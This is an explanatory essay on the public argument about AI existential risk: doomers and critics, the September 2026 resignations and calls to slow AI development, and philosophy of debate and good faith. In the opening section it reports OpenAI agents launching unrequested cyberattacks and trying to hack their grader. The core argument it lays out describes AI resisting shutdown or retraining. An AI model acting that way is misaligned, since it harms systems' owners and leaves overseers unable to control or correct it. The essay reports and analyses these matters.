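# How to argue about AI risk in public: the battle of ideas, good faith and accountability

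## What is the public argument about AI risk, and who takes part?

The public argument about AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. This possibility is called existential risk from AI. AI researchers and members of a few online forums had discussed it for years before newspapers and parliaments took it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model. In May of that year, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. People now argue about it in essays and podcasts, on debate stages, in political campaigns and on the social platform X. People who think the risk is high are often called "doomers", a label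 many of them dislike. Their critics disagree with one another almost as much as with them.

### The core argument

Doomers differ over details, but most of them hold some version of this:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability at most intellectual work, including the work of building better AI.
2. Companies will build these systems to pursue goals on their own, because that makes them useful.
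3. Nobody has a reliable method for making a system's goals match what people want, so its goals may not be ours.
4. A system with different goals and greater ability than its makers may resist being switched off or retrained, and may succeed.
5. People could then lose control for good, or die, with no second attempt.

The opening step is easier to imagine than it once was. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and may be only a year or two away. By September, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He also dwells on an incident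 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident is decent evidence that an AI system's behaviour can depart from its makers' instructions. It is much weaker evidence that people cannot correct such a system, because the damage was small, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a milder case of its own, could still pause some of their tests and add monitoring.

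Because the argument is a chain, modest differences along it make large ones at the end. Suppose someone gives each of the first four steps an 80 per cent chance, granted the steps before it. Multiplying the four gives about 41 per cent. At 30 per cent a step, the answer is under 1 per cent. (This is only an illustration; few people reach their view by multiplying.)

P(doom) is a half-joking name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, and journalists picked it up in 2023. Estimates vary widely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic, has put his below 0.01 per cent, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known doomer, puts his above 95. When the research group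 AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century was 5 per cent and the mean was 14.4. People also dispute whether such figures mean anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do.

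### How critics reject it

Much of the disagreement depends on one disputed claim, or crux. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) identifies it as the claim that people will eventually build autonomous systems they cannot control at all. Many critics think the chance of this is negligible. LeCun's reason is that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in drive to preserve itself, so there is no reason to expect it to resist correction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) cites with approval, expects the dangers to arrive slowly enough for people to see them and change course.

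Other critics think the question itself is confused. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argues that the feared superintelligence is defined only very vaguely, and that the word "intelligence" leads people to treat a neural network as a brain. On this view, people mistake more fluent text for better reasoning, and the real danger is misplaced trust in brittle machines. The complaint about definitions still holds, because "smarter than humans" could mean many things and an argument that switches between them proves little. The factual claims have held up poorly. Salvaggio called the evidence for progress toward general AI flimsy and the machines "hopelessly stupid", but within a year agents were launching cyberattacks that their makers had not ordered.

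Other critics leave the core argument alone but object to how much attention it gets. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Some of the sharpest replies came from researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies but thought the letter favoured speculative dangers over harms already under way. Schneier and Sanders say these harms include racially skewed policing, software that marks down women's résumés, and traumatic, low-paid work for contractors in Kenya. They describe the doomers' fears as "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have. The objection has force where money and lawmakers' time are scarce, but it can't show that any step of the core argument is false, and Schneier and Sanders grant that a civilisation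 can tackle more than one problem at a time. It also depends on the catastrophe being far off, while many doomers now talk about the next ten years.

Other people would accept some risk for the sake of AI's potential benefits. The investor Reid Hoffman, quoted by Schneier and Sanders, said the answer is "not to slow down technology but to accelerate it". Amodei offers some of the best support for this view, though he does not draw Hoffman's conclusion. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which shows how delay can also harm people. Someone who reasons this way may accept that every step of the core argument is possible, but disagree about how large the risk is and whether a delay would reduce it.

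### More than two sides

These objections are hard to reconcile. A critic who thinks AI is brittle and oversold has little in common with one who expects it to cure cancer, except that they oppose the same side. Two such critics were on the same team at the 2023 Munk Debate in Canada. LeCun spoke for AI's promise, while the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that AI would pose an existential threat in the near term and worried about jobs and disinformation. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued against them that the threat was real.

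A LessWrong post from that year, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, explains the confusion by sorting speakers into doomers, "boosters" such as LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen, and "realists" such as Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team. Any two groups agree on something that the third denies.

| Claim | Who accepts it | Who denies it |
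|---|---|---|
| AI poses serious dangers that need more attention | Doomers and realists | Boosters |
| Extinction should not be a big worry right now | Realists and boosters | Doomers |
| AI is advancing very fast, and human-level systems may be only years away | Boosters and doomers | Realists |

So a listener who hears a doomer and a realist agree that AI is dangerous, and then watches them accuse each other of wasting everyone's time, has not misheard. ("Realist" is a loaded word, as a reader of the post pointed out, since it half-awards the argument to the people who bear it.)

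The map's oddest omission, which another reader spotted, is the heads of the big laboratories, who warn about extinction but build the technology anyway because they think AI will save us if they get it right. The same reader thought this the most confusing position of all for the public, which seems fair. Schneier and Sanders add "warriors", who see AI chiefly as a contest with China or a weapon for terrorists. Some people also don't fit neatly into one group. Bengio worries about both extinction and who holds power over AI, while Mitchell has accepted that existential risk is possible but ranks it lower. Doomers themselves want anything from more research to a complete shutdown.

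It is safer to classify positions than people. Bristow and colleagues argue that once people sort themselves into exclusive camps, stereotypes harden and the camps lose the members who could explain one side to the other. They study the split between researchers who work on AI's present harms and those who work on its long-run dangers, and they find a good deal of common ground, including support for many of the same policies.

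### The word "doomer"

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI risk, and in its earlier uses it meant someone resigned to disaster. In the 2000s, people used it on internet forums whose members expected society to collapse once oil ran short. By 2018, users of the message board 4chan had made the doomer a cartoon of a young man in a dark beanie who had given up. Soon afterwards, people began applying the word to those who thought climate catastrophe was unavoidable.

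That history makes "doomer" an awkward name for people who campaign to prevent a catastrophe. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, uses it in the newer, more neutral sense, for those who argue that we face a high risk of extinction from AI. Amodei keeps the older overtones. By "doomerism" he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He blames sensational voices of 2023 and 2024 for provoking a backlash, and says that people accuse his own company of doomerism. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, which might make him a doomer by Ough's definition but not by his own. Some people accept the name cheerfully. Liron Shapira, who hosts an interview show called *Doom Debates*, billed himself as an "AI doomer" in one episode.

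### September 2026

Views on slowing AI development were shifting inside the laboratories before the public noticed. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In *Pacing consensus*, on 6 September, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) quoted Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

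Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) put the reach of his posts at more than 100 million people overnight. That figure probably counts views, so it doesn't show how many people read the posts or were persuaded by them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet.

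Insiders had given much the same warning before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg suspects that timing made the difference for Coxon. Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, American opinion had turned against data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, and a public already angry at the industry was readier to listen. He also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Since a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, Coxon's reach is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma.

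Politicians answered within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Accusations about motive came just as fast. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the affair a "psy op".

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his call to slow down. He made a narrower request than many doomers do: outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He said that pacing did not mean halting, and he thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all agreed that the pace should slow. *AI's most powerful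 CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the whole turn took nine hours. President Donald Trump did not join them; The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. The argument now had a mass audience, and that autumn the blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated it in an exchange of letters.

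### Truth, persuasion and policy

A person who speaks in public about AI risk may be trying to find out what is true, to win over an audience, or to change what governments and companies do. One speech can serve all of these aims without being dishonest, but each aim has its own test of success, and the aims conflict. Someone looking for the truth should point out the weakest step in their own argument, which seldom wins over an audience. A campaigner building a coalition may prefer wording vague enough for allies who disagree to accept. Salvaggio observes that the language that works in AI policymaking is chosen less to describe the world than to move people to act.

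Coxon's post fares differently on each test. As persuasion it was very successful, at least in reach. On policy, a reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that it left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next", which is a reasonable complaint but has no bearing on whether the warning was accurate. On truth, the post made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's reply partly confirms this, though his figure, above 10 per cent, covered the next ten years, a longer period. The second is that those people are right, and a colleague's agreement is weak evidence for that.

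Critics also blur the aims. One response to Hubinger was titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which turns a forecast into a threat. The response raises a serious moral question about people who keep building something they give a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody, but outrage at them doesn't show whether the estimate is right. Similarly, when critics accuse doomers of "fearmongering", they describe a claim's effect on the audience, and a frightening claim may still be true.

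The confusion is easiest to miss in arguments about policy, because people can support the same measure for different reasons. The employees who signed the July statement asked for the means to slow down if the need arose. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50, much as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. A critic who refutes the 50 per cent estimate has not yet given the other signatories a reason to withdraw.

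## Is a battle of ideas a good model for settling it?

The battle of ideas is an old model for dealing with disagreement, in which opposed positions compete in the open and the better argument is supposed to tend to win. It only partly suits the dispute over AI risk. Open conflict helps people find the flaws in an argument, but it is a poor way to get the people arguing to agree, and it may not end before somebody has to act.

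Hardly anyone in the AI debate seems to use the phrase "battle of ideas". It is mostly associated with a British festival called the Battle of Ideas, which in October 2026 offered almost 120 panels and more than 400 speakers. The festival's founder, Claire Fox, defends the battle of ideas in spiked's *Why the Battle of Ideas matters in our age of censorship* (2026) as a remedy for censorship, arguing that people should be free to hear blunt views and answer back. Her argument is about what people should be allowed to say, so someone could accept it and still doubt that talk settles anything. Reporters on AI use cruder military language. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) has "warring camps" and "battle lines". McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, also describes a battle, but immediately adds that it has more than two sides.

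Among the disputants, the investor Marc Andreessen probably comes closest to treating the dispute as a battle of ideas. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay on the policy debate, quotes a line from his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* saying that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. His list includes existential risk, tech ethics and risk management. He has already decided that these ideas should lose, rather than inviting them to compete. Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker talk of duels. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, jokes that he proposed a public debate because Californian law forbids him to propose a duel. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, says he "deloped", a duellist's word for missing on purpose. Both men think live debates are a bad way to look for the truth.

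### The case for open conflict

In 1643 the English Parliament ordered that nobody print a book without a licenser's approval. Milton objected in *The Areopagitica* (1644), asking "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" His honest disputant draws up reasons like an army, calls the adversary out onto the plain and offers him the advantage of wind and sun. Milton considers opponents who lie in ambush or hide behind a licenser cowards. So the battle metaphor included rules of fair combat from the start. It also excluded some views, since Milton would not tolerate "popery, and open superstition", as the study guide LitCharts points out. He offered little argument for his optimism beyond the rhetorical question, and plenty of people have seen truth lose in open debate.

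John Stuart Mill kept the conclusion and dropped the optimism. In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859) he dismisses as a pleasant falsehood the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution. By his count the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and each time the authorities put it down. Truth's one real advantage is that somebody will probably rediscover it, over the course of ages. Mill gives four separate reasons for letting people contest any opinion at all:

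1. The opinion that people want to silence may be true, and anyone who rules this out is claiming to be infallible.
2. Even a false opinion often contains some truth. The prevailing view is seldom the whole truth, and only a collision with its rivals can supply what it lacks.
3. Suppose the prevailing view is the whole truth. People who never have to defend it will still hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it.
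4. In time they may lose even its meaning, and repeat a formula that has no effect on how they live.

These rest on Mill's view of why human judgement deserves any trust. He thinks people constantly make mistakes but can correct them through discussion and experience together. Experience alone isn't enough, because people usually need discussion to work out what the facts mean.

Mill also has an answer for critics who call talk of extinction harmful without addressing whether it is true. He says that whether an opinion is useful is as open to dispute as the opinion itself, and that its truth is part of its usefulness. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Focusing on extinction instead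 may well be a mistake, but nobody can say how bad a mistake without some view of how likely extinction is. Doomers who want critics to keep quiet because complacency could kill people make the same error, since the danger of complacency also depends on how likely extinction is.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court, compared the contest of ideas to a market in 1919. The court had upheld the convictions of a group of Russian immigrants who circulated leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Dissenting in *Abrams v. United States*, Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power to "get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Read literally, this would make a claim's popularity the best evidence for it. Later writers turned Holmes's comparison into "the marketplace of ideas". The legal scholar Stanley Ingber argued in 1984 that such a market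 favours familiar views and people who already have money and access to the media. In 1996 the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox raised a perhaps more basic objection, that a competitive market supplies what buyers want and economics gives no reason to assume they want the truth.

Karl Popper's version avoids this problem because he judged a theory by whether it survived attempts to refute it, regardless of how many people liked it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he argued that nobody can prove a scientific theory, but people can look for an observation that would refute it. He didn't need scientists to be impartial. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he attributed the objectivity of science to the "friendly-hostile" cooperation of many scientists, who can each be stubborn as long as others can check their work. This is the most attractive form of the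 model but also the most demanding, because the parties need some idea of what would count as a refutation. They barely have one for the central claim about AI. Most doomers would also expect no catastrophe to have happened yet, and the observation that would settle the matter in their favour would come too late to be useful.

### Why people may reason better against an opponent

The argumentative theory of reasoning, which the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber set out in 2011, gives the model some unexpected support. It holds that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people find reasons that will convince others and judge the reasons that others offer them. This would explain why people so reliably look for evidence in favour of what they already believe. The habit is a defect in someone thinking alone, but it is useful to an advocate, and it lets people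 who disagree divide the work of finding reasons for each side.

Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? Most people pick the E and the 4, or the E alone. The correct answer is the E and the 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it. Only about 10 per cent of people get this right on their own, according to *Reasoning as a social competence*, in which Sperber and Mercier treat the puzzle as a clue to what reasoning is for.

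In a study published in 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates. Thirty-two worked alone, and 9 per cent solved it. The other 111 discussed it in 20 groups of five or six, and 15 of the groups, or 75 per cent, solved it. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups had reasoned their way to the answer rather than simply copying a confident member or giving in to pressure. Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9 per cent alone to 50 per cent in groups in one case and from 20 to 63 per cent in another, but these are still very large effects for psychology.

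The selection task results are limited evidence about disputes over AI. The task has a correct answer that anyone can check once somebody has explained why the 7 matters, and the students had no reputation at stake in choosing the 4. Disputes about AI have no answer that can be checked so easily, and the people arguing do have reputations at stake. Results are also weaker on a task closer to everyday argument. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso asked 239 Argentinian undergraduates to evaluate syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better at evaluating invalid syllogisms, and a public listening to a dispute most needs to spot bad arguments. Moshman himself accepts that groups can be less rational than their members, and thinks that whether they are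 depends largely on respect for reasons and for persons.

The participants apparently don't have to be on the same side. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced friendly discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions in which people's incentives conflicted. The bidders learned as much as members of cooperative groups did, and they carried some of it over to new problems. This is probably the best experimental support for a battle of ideas. But Maciejovsky and Budescu attributed the learning to pooled information and to payoff feedback, meaning that bidders found out how their choices had paid. Doomers and critics can pool information, but they get no such feedback on the question that divides them most.

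### Arguments as soldiers

Other writers think the military metaphor does damage. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), George Lakoff and Mark Johnson noted that people often talk about argument as if it were war, in which they attack weak points, defend positions and shoot down claims. They held that the metaphor shapes what people do as well as how they speak, and they invited readers to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance. Their evidence is mostly linguistic, so it supports their description of how people talk much better than it supports any claim that a different vocabulary would make people argue more fairly.

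In 1983 the philosopher Janice Moulton complained that her colleagues treated the adversary method, in which one defends a claim against the strongest opposition available, as the whole of good reasoning. She wrote that they therefore mistook aggression for competence, and that they gave most of their attention to isolated claims that a counterexample could defeat, neglecting whole systems of ideas. The AI debate contains many such claims. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that Alexander helped to write, includes an ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, and Pinker opens his November essay by quoting it. A detailed scenario is easy to attack because every added detail makes it less probable. But a reader who finds this one absurd has learned little about the general worry, which could come true in many other ways.

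Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known doomer, described a different kind of harm in a 2007 essay, *Politics Is the Mind-Killer*. In politics, he wrote, people use arguments as soldiers. Once they choose a side, they back every argument for it, because questioning one feels like stabbing a comrade in the back. A doomer who reasons like this has to treat the attack by OpenAI's agents as proof that nobody can correct AI systems, while a critic who does the same has to deny that the attack is evidence of any risk.

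Julia Galef built *The Scout Mindset* (2021) on the contrast. Her soldier asks "can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one, whereas a scout wants an accurate map. Galef's model scout is Georges Picquart, a French officer who disliked Jews but realised in 1896 that the army had convicted the Jewish captain Alfred Dreyfus of another man's treason. Picquart said so and went to prison for it. One man could discover the truth by scouting, but getting France to accept it took another ten years and one of the most bitter public fights in its history.

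So the two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on who is supposed to benefit. Mill thought that free discussion often makes partisans worse, as each side rejects a truth more violently for hearing it from an enemy, but that it helps the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", who hears both. He thought even one-sided advocates do some good, since they're usually the most energetic and force attention to what the majority has missed. Public debate can therefore work with partisan advocates, provided that enough of the audience is impartial and hears both sides. That can't be taken for granted with AI risk. *AI Risks* observes that the factions sometimes answer one another in public but more often promote their views without acknowledging any alternative, and bystanders learn little when the sides don't engage with each other.

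### Opposing a claim without opposing a person

Some of the hostility is optional. In *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999), Trudy Govier distinguished a minimal adversariality from the kind that people add to it. Anyone who argues that a claim is true must think that those who deny it are mistaken, and to that extent opposes them. When Yoshua Bengio holds that AI threatens human survival and Melanie Mitchell holds that it doesn't in the near term, neither can avoid this much opposition. They can avoid contempt, name-calling and the wish to see the other person humiliated, which Govier called ancillary. (What else they owe each other is a matter of good faith.)

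Phyllis Rooney objected in 2010 that even the minimal version concedes too much, because disagreeing with a belief doesn't make the person who holds it an opponent. Someone who corrects my mistake has helped me. Her objection seems right about two colleagues checking a proof, but it fits less well when people disagree over whether a company may train its next model, because one side will not get what it wants.

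Catarina Dutilh Novaes takes account of that difference in *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* (2021). She argues that how adversarial or cooperative an argument should be depends on things outside it, above all on how much the parties' interests already conflict. She therefore rejects both the view that argument is adversarial by nature and the view that it should always be cooperative. People who mostly want the same thing do better to reason together, but when they don't, adversarial argument is a reasonable way to manage the conflict and much better than the alternatives. Applying this to AI requires some idea of whether doomers and critics want different things.

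### Mistake or conflict?

The usual terms for this come from Alexander's 2018 blog post *Conflict vs. Mistake*. Mistake theorists think of politics as medicine. Society is ill and everyone wants it to recover, but the doctors disagree about the diagnosis, so debate and evidence are what matter. Conflict theorists think of politics as war between groups with different interests. They give debate a minor role at best, because the powerful already understand the situation and like it. Alexander found mistake theory more helpful, though he allowed that each could be partly true.

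There is good evidence for mistake theory in the AI case. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* argues that apparent clashes of values often rest on unstated factual assumptions. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15 per cent chance that by 2030 there would be an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of panels that would capture the sun's entire output. Two months earlier the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to America's annual growth. With such different forecasts, the two could share every value and still find each other's policies bewildering.

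Conflict theorists also have evidence. *AI Risks* calls the dispute both an argument about technology and "a contest about control and power". The writer Daniel Faggella has predicted that AI laboratories will advertise safety out of ordinary self-interest, as oil companies advertise emission cuts. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups amplified attacks on people who warn about AI, including the claim that the warnings are a paid influence campaign. He grants that well-funded groups also work hard to spread those warnings.

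A rough way to tell whether a dispute comes from error or from conflicting interests is to ask what would remain of it if everyone knew the facts. If the chance of extinction turned out to be one in a million, the doomers' case for slowing down would collapse, but people would still fight over jobs, data centres and who gets the money. If it were 50 per cent, almost everyone would want to stop, including investors, who couldn't profit if everyone died. The remaining conflict would be over who stops first and who checks that the others have stopped. At either extreme, the argument about extinction exists mostly because some people are wrong about the risk.

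In between, interests matter much more. At 5 per cent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a founder who stands to make a fortune may think the gamble worthwhile, while most of the people who share the danger would gain far less if it succeeds. Someone with an incurable disease may want to go faster for a more sympathetic reason. These people could agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Interests can also lead to factual errors, because people who profit from a belief have a motive not to examine it. Their arguments can still be sound, though, and have to be examined to find out. On AI risk, then, it makes sense to treat disagreement about the size of the danger as a possible mistake, and disagreement about who may impose it on whom as a conflict of interests.

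### Short of time, and perhaps of second chances

Mill expected truths to resurface over ages. Many doomers think the decisions about AI will be made within ten years, and Amodei's forecast leaves even less time. If these timelines are right, the battle of ideas may well produce the correct answer too late for anyone to use it. That isn't a reason to stop arguing, but people don't have to wait for the argument to be settled before they act. Mill wrote that they have to act on the best opinion available, and that they are entitled to do so because everyone remains free to show it wrong. A parliament can therefore pass a law on AI, or decide against one, while the argument continues.

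Money is another problem for this model, because some people can buy much more attention than others, and Milton's battle was supposed to be open to both sides. Isackson (2026), in *The Luxury of Discussion*, discusses a debate broadcast by the BBC in which Stephanie Hare praised the "luxury" of open discussion in liberal democracies and Nate Soares warned of an unconstrained race toward disaster. Isackson asks whether a debate is really open when AI laboratories hold so much unaccountable financial power. The question is fair, but it also applies to the donors who fund the warnings. Spending determines which claims people hear repeatedly without making them true, so the number of voices on a side is very weak evidence of the quality of its arguments.

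The most serious problem is that a wrong answer may be permanent. Mill trusted judgement because people correct their errors through discussion and experience, and Popper's scientists learn from theories that fail. Holmes relied on something similar. Healy (2020) points out that Holmes used the word "experiment" three times in the last paragraph of his dissent, and thinks this neglected metaphor may explain Holmes's view of free speech better than the market metaphor does. Holmes wrote that every day we have to "wager our salvation upon some prophecy based upon imperfect ...". But people can learn from an experiment only if they survive it. If doomers are right about the danger and lose the argument, nobody will be left to learn from the result. If they are wrong and win, the harm could be terrible, because people will die of diseases that AI might have cured, but the survivors can notice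 the error and change course.

That asymmetry favours reversible steps, but it can't decide the argument. Anybody can describe a catastrophe that allows no second attempt, and a society that deferred to every such description would never do anything. The danger also has to be likely enough to take seriously, and critics deny that it is. They also dispute that the catastrophe would be irreversible. The policy writer Dean Ball, opposing a Californian AI safety bill, said he had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for evidence would mean acting too late. Alexander compared such objections to refusing to make nuclear plants safe until one has melted down. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* treats this disagreement as a factual question about whether an AI catastrophe could happen without smaller failures to warn of it. This is one of the few parts of the dispute where both sides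 have a strong reason to want an early answer.

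## What makes an exchange good faith?

In a good-faith exchange, both sides say what they believe, represent each other fairly and would change their minds if they heard a better argument. "Good faith" is an old term for honest dealing. According to an essay in Christianity Today, it appears in Magna Carta, whose signatories swore to keep their promises "in good faith and without deceit".

In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), the blogger Zack M. Davis defines bad faith as a form of deceit in which people's apparent reasons for doing something aren't their real ones. A soldier who waves a flag of surrender and then opens fire is acting in bad faith, but a soldier in uniform who shoots at you isn't, because he is doing what he appears to be doing. By this definition, people can be hostile in good faith, and some of what is called bad faith in the AI debate is only rudeness, partisanship or error.

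### Rude, partisan or wrong

When Ben Landau Taylor criticised forecasts of AI progress in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader replied that the passage was among the worst things they had heard from him. The reader added that they respected him a lot and also expected advanced AI later than many people do, though for quite different reasons. The reply was harsh but in good faith, because the reader hid nothing and volunteered a point of agreement. A lobbyist who warmly thanks campaigners for raising their concerns, then works to kill the bill they came to support, is more polite but acts in worse faith. Politeness can even get in the way of good faith. ICAR's *Rules*, a reference entry on argument, points out that people who worry too much about a relationship find it difficult to express disagreement at all.

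Good faith doesn't require neutrality either. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), began a challenge to doomers by admitting that he doesn't think AI is intelligent, or that current techniques will make it so. He called worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He said this first so that nobody could accuse him of bargaining in bad faith. Readers can allow for a bias they know about, which they can't do when a columnist who has already decided that doomers are cranks pretends to be weighing both sides.

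Sincere people are often wrong. Salvaggio writes that in discussions of AI risk he meets many friendly people and often "an unshakable belief in imagined threats". If the threats are imaginary, those people are mistaken, but they aren't lying. An executive, by contrast, might privately think that talk of extinction is nonsense and repeat it anyway because it makes his product sound powerful. He would be lying even if the warnings turned out to be right.

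### Grice and Habermas on honest speech

In 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice gave lectures in which he tried to explain how people mean more than they literally say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, somebody asks whether you could close the door, and you close it instead of answering yes. Grice thought listeners manage this because they assume the speaker is following a cooperative principle, which is to contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. He spelled it out in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as people need and no more. They should say nothing they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. They should also be relevant and clear.

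Because listeners rely on these maxims, a speaker can deceive them with a true sentence. Suppose a company announces that it has found no evidence that its new model would resist being switched off. People will assume that it looked. If it never ran a test, the announcement is true but misleading. A University of Washington summary of Grice distinguishes this quiet violation from opting out. An engineer who says she isn't allowed to discuss the test has opted out, which is frustrating but deceives nobody. Maxims can also clash, as when an interviewer asks for somebody's P(doom). The audience wants a number, but hardly anyone has adequate evidence for one. The honest response is to give a figure and admit that it's a guess.

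Grice's principle is an incomplete standard for public argument because it depends on a purpose that both parties accept, and people arguing about AI may not have one. If a researcher wants to find out whether the danger is real while a campaigner wants to win over the audience, each may contribute what their own purpose requires.

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who died in 2026, thought that people who speak to one another take on a shared purpose whether they like it or not, namely reaching an understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that every utterance makes three claims at once: that its content is true, that it is right by the norms people share, and that the speaker is sincere. A listener can reject any of them. Take Jacob Coxon's charge that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". A critic who thinks extinction wildly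 unlikely denies that it is true. Someone who thinks employees shouldn't denounce their colleagues in public denies that it was right. Elon Musk, who called the affair a "psy op", went for the sincerity. (The philosopher Andreas Dorschel objected that people also reject utterances for their volume or style, and plenty of people have dismissed doomers for sounding hysterical.)

Habermas contrasted communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, with strategic action, in which they try to influence others to get what they want. The closest thing to bad faith in his scheme is disguised strategic action, in which a speaker lets listeners believe, falsely, that she is trying to reach an understanding. He tended to assume that strategic actors are selfish, but many of his critics disagreed. In the AI debate, for example, someone who privately puts the risk at 10 per cent but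 says 50 to frighten lawmakers into acting deceives them even if she only wants to save lives.

Nobody can prove their sincerity by argument. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that listeners have to compare what people say with what they do. If a son says he cares about his parents but always ignores them, listeners have grounds to doubt him. Many people apply this test to the heads of AI laboratories, who warn of extinction but keep building AI. The mismatch is a good reason to demand an explanation, but several are possible. The heads may not believe the warning, or they may believe it and think that somebody more reckless would build AI if they stopped. They may also be deceiving themselves, which on Habermas's account can be insincerity too.

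For Habermas, good faith depends on the rules of a discussion as well as the honesty of the people in it. His rules let anyone who can speak and act take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop them. He knew that real discussions seldom meet these conditions, but he thought that people have to assume them when they argue seriously, and can use them to notice exclusion or manipulation. An engineer who would lose her job for criticising her employer can't take part on these terms, however sincere everybody else is.

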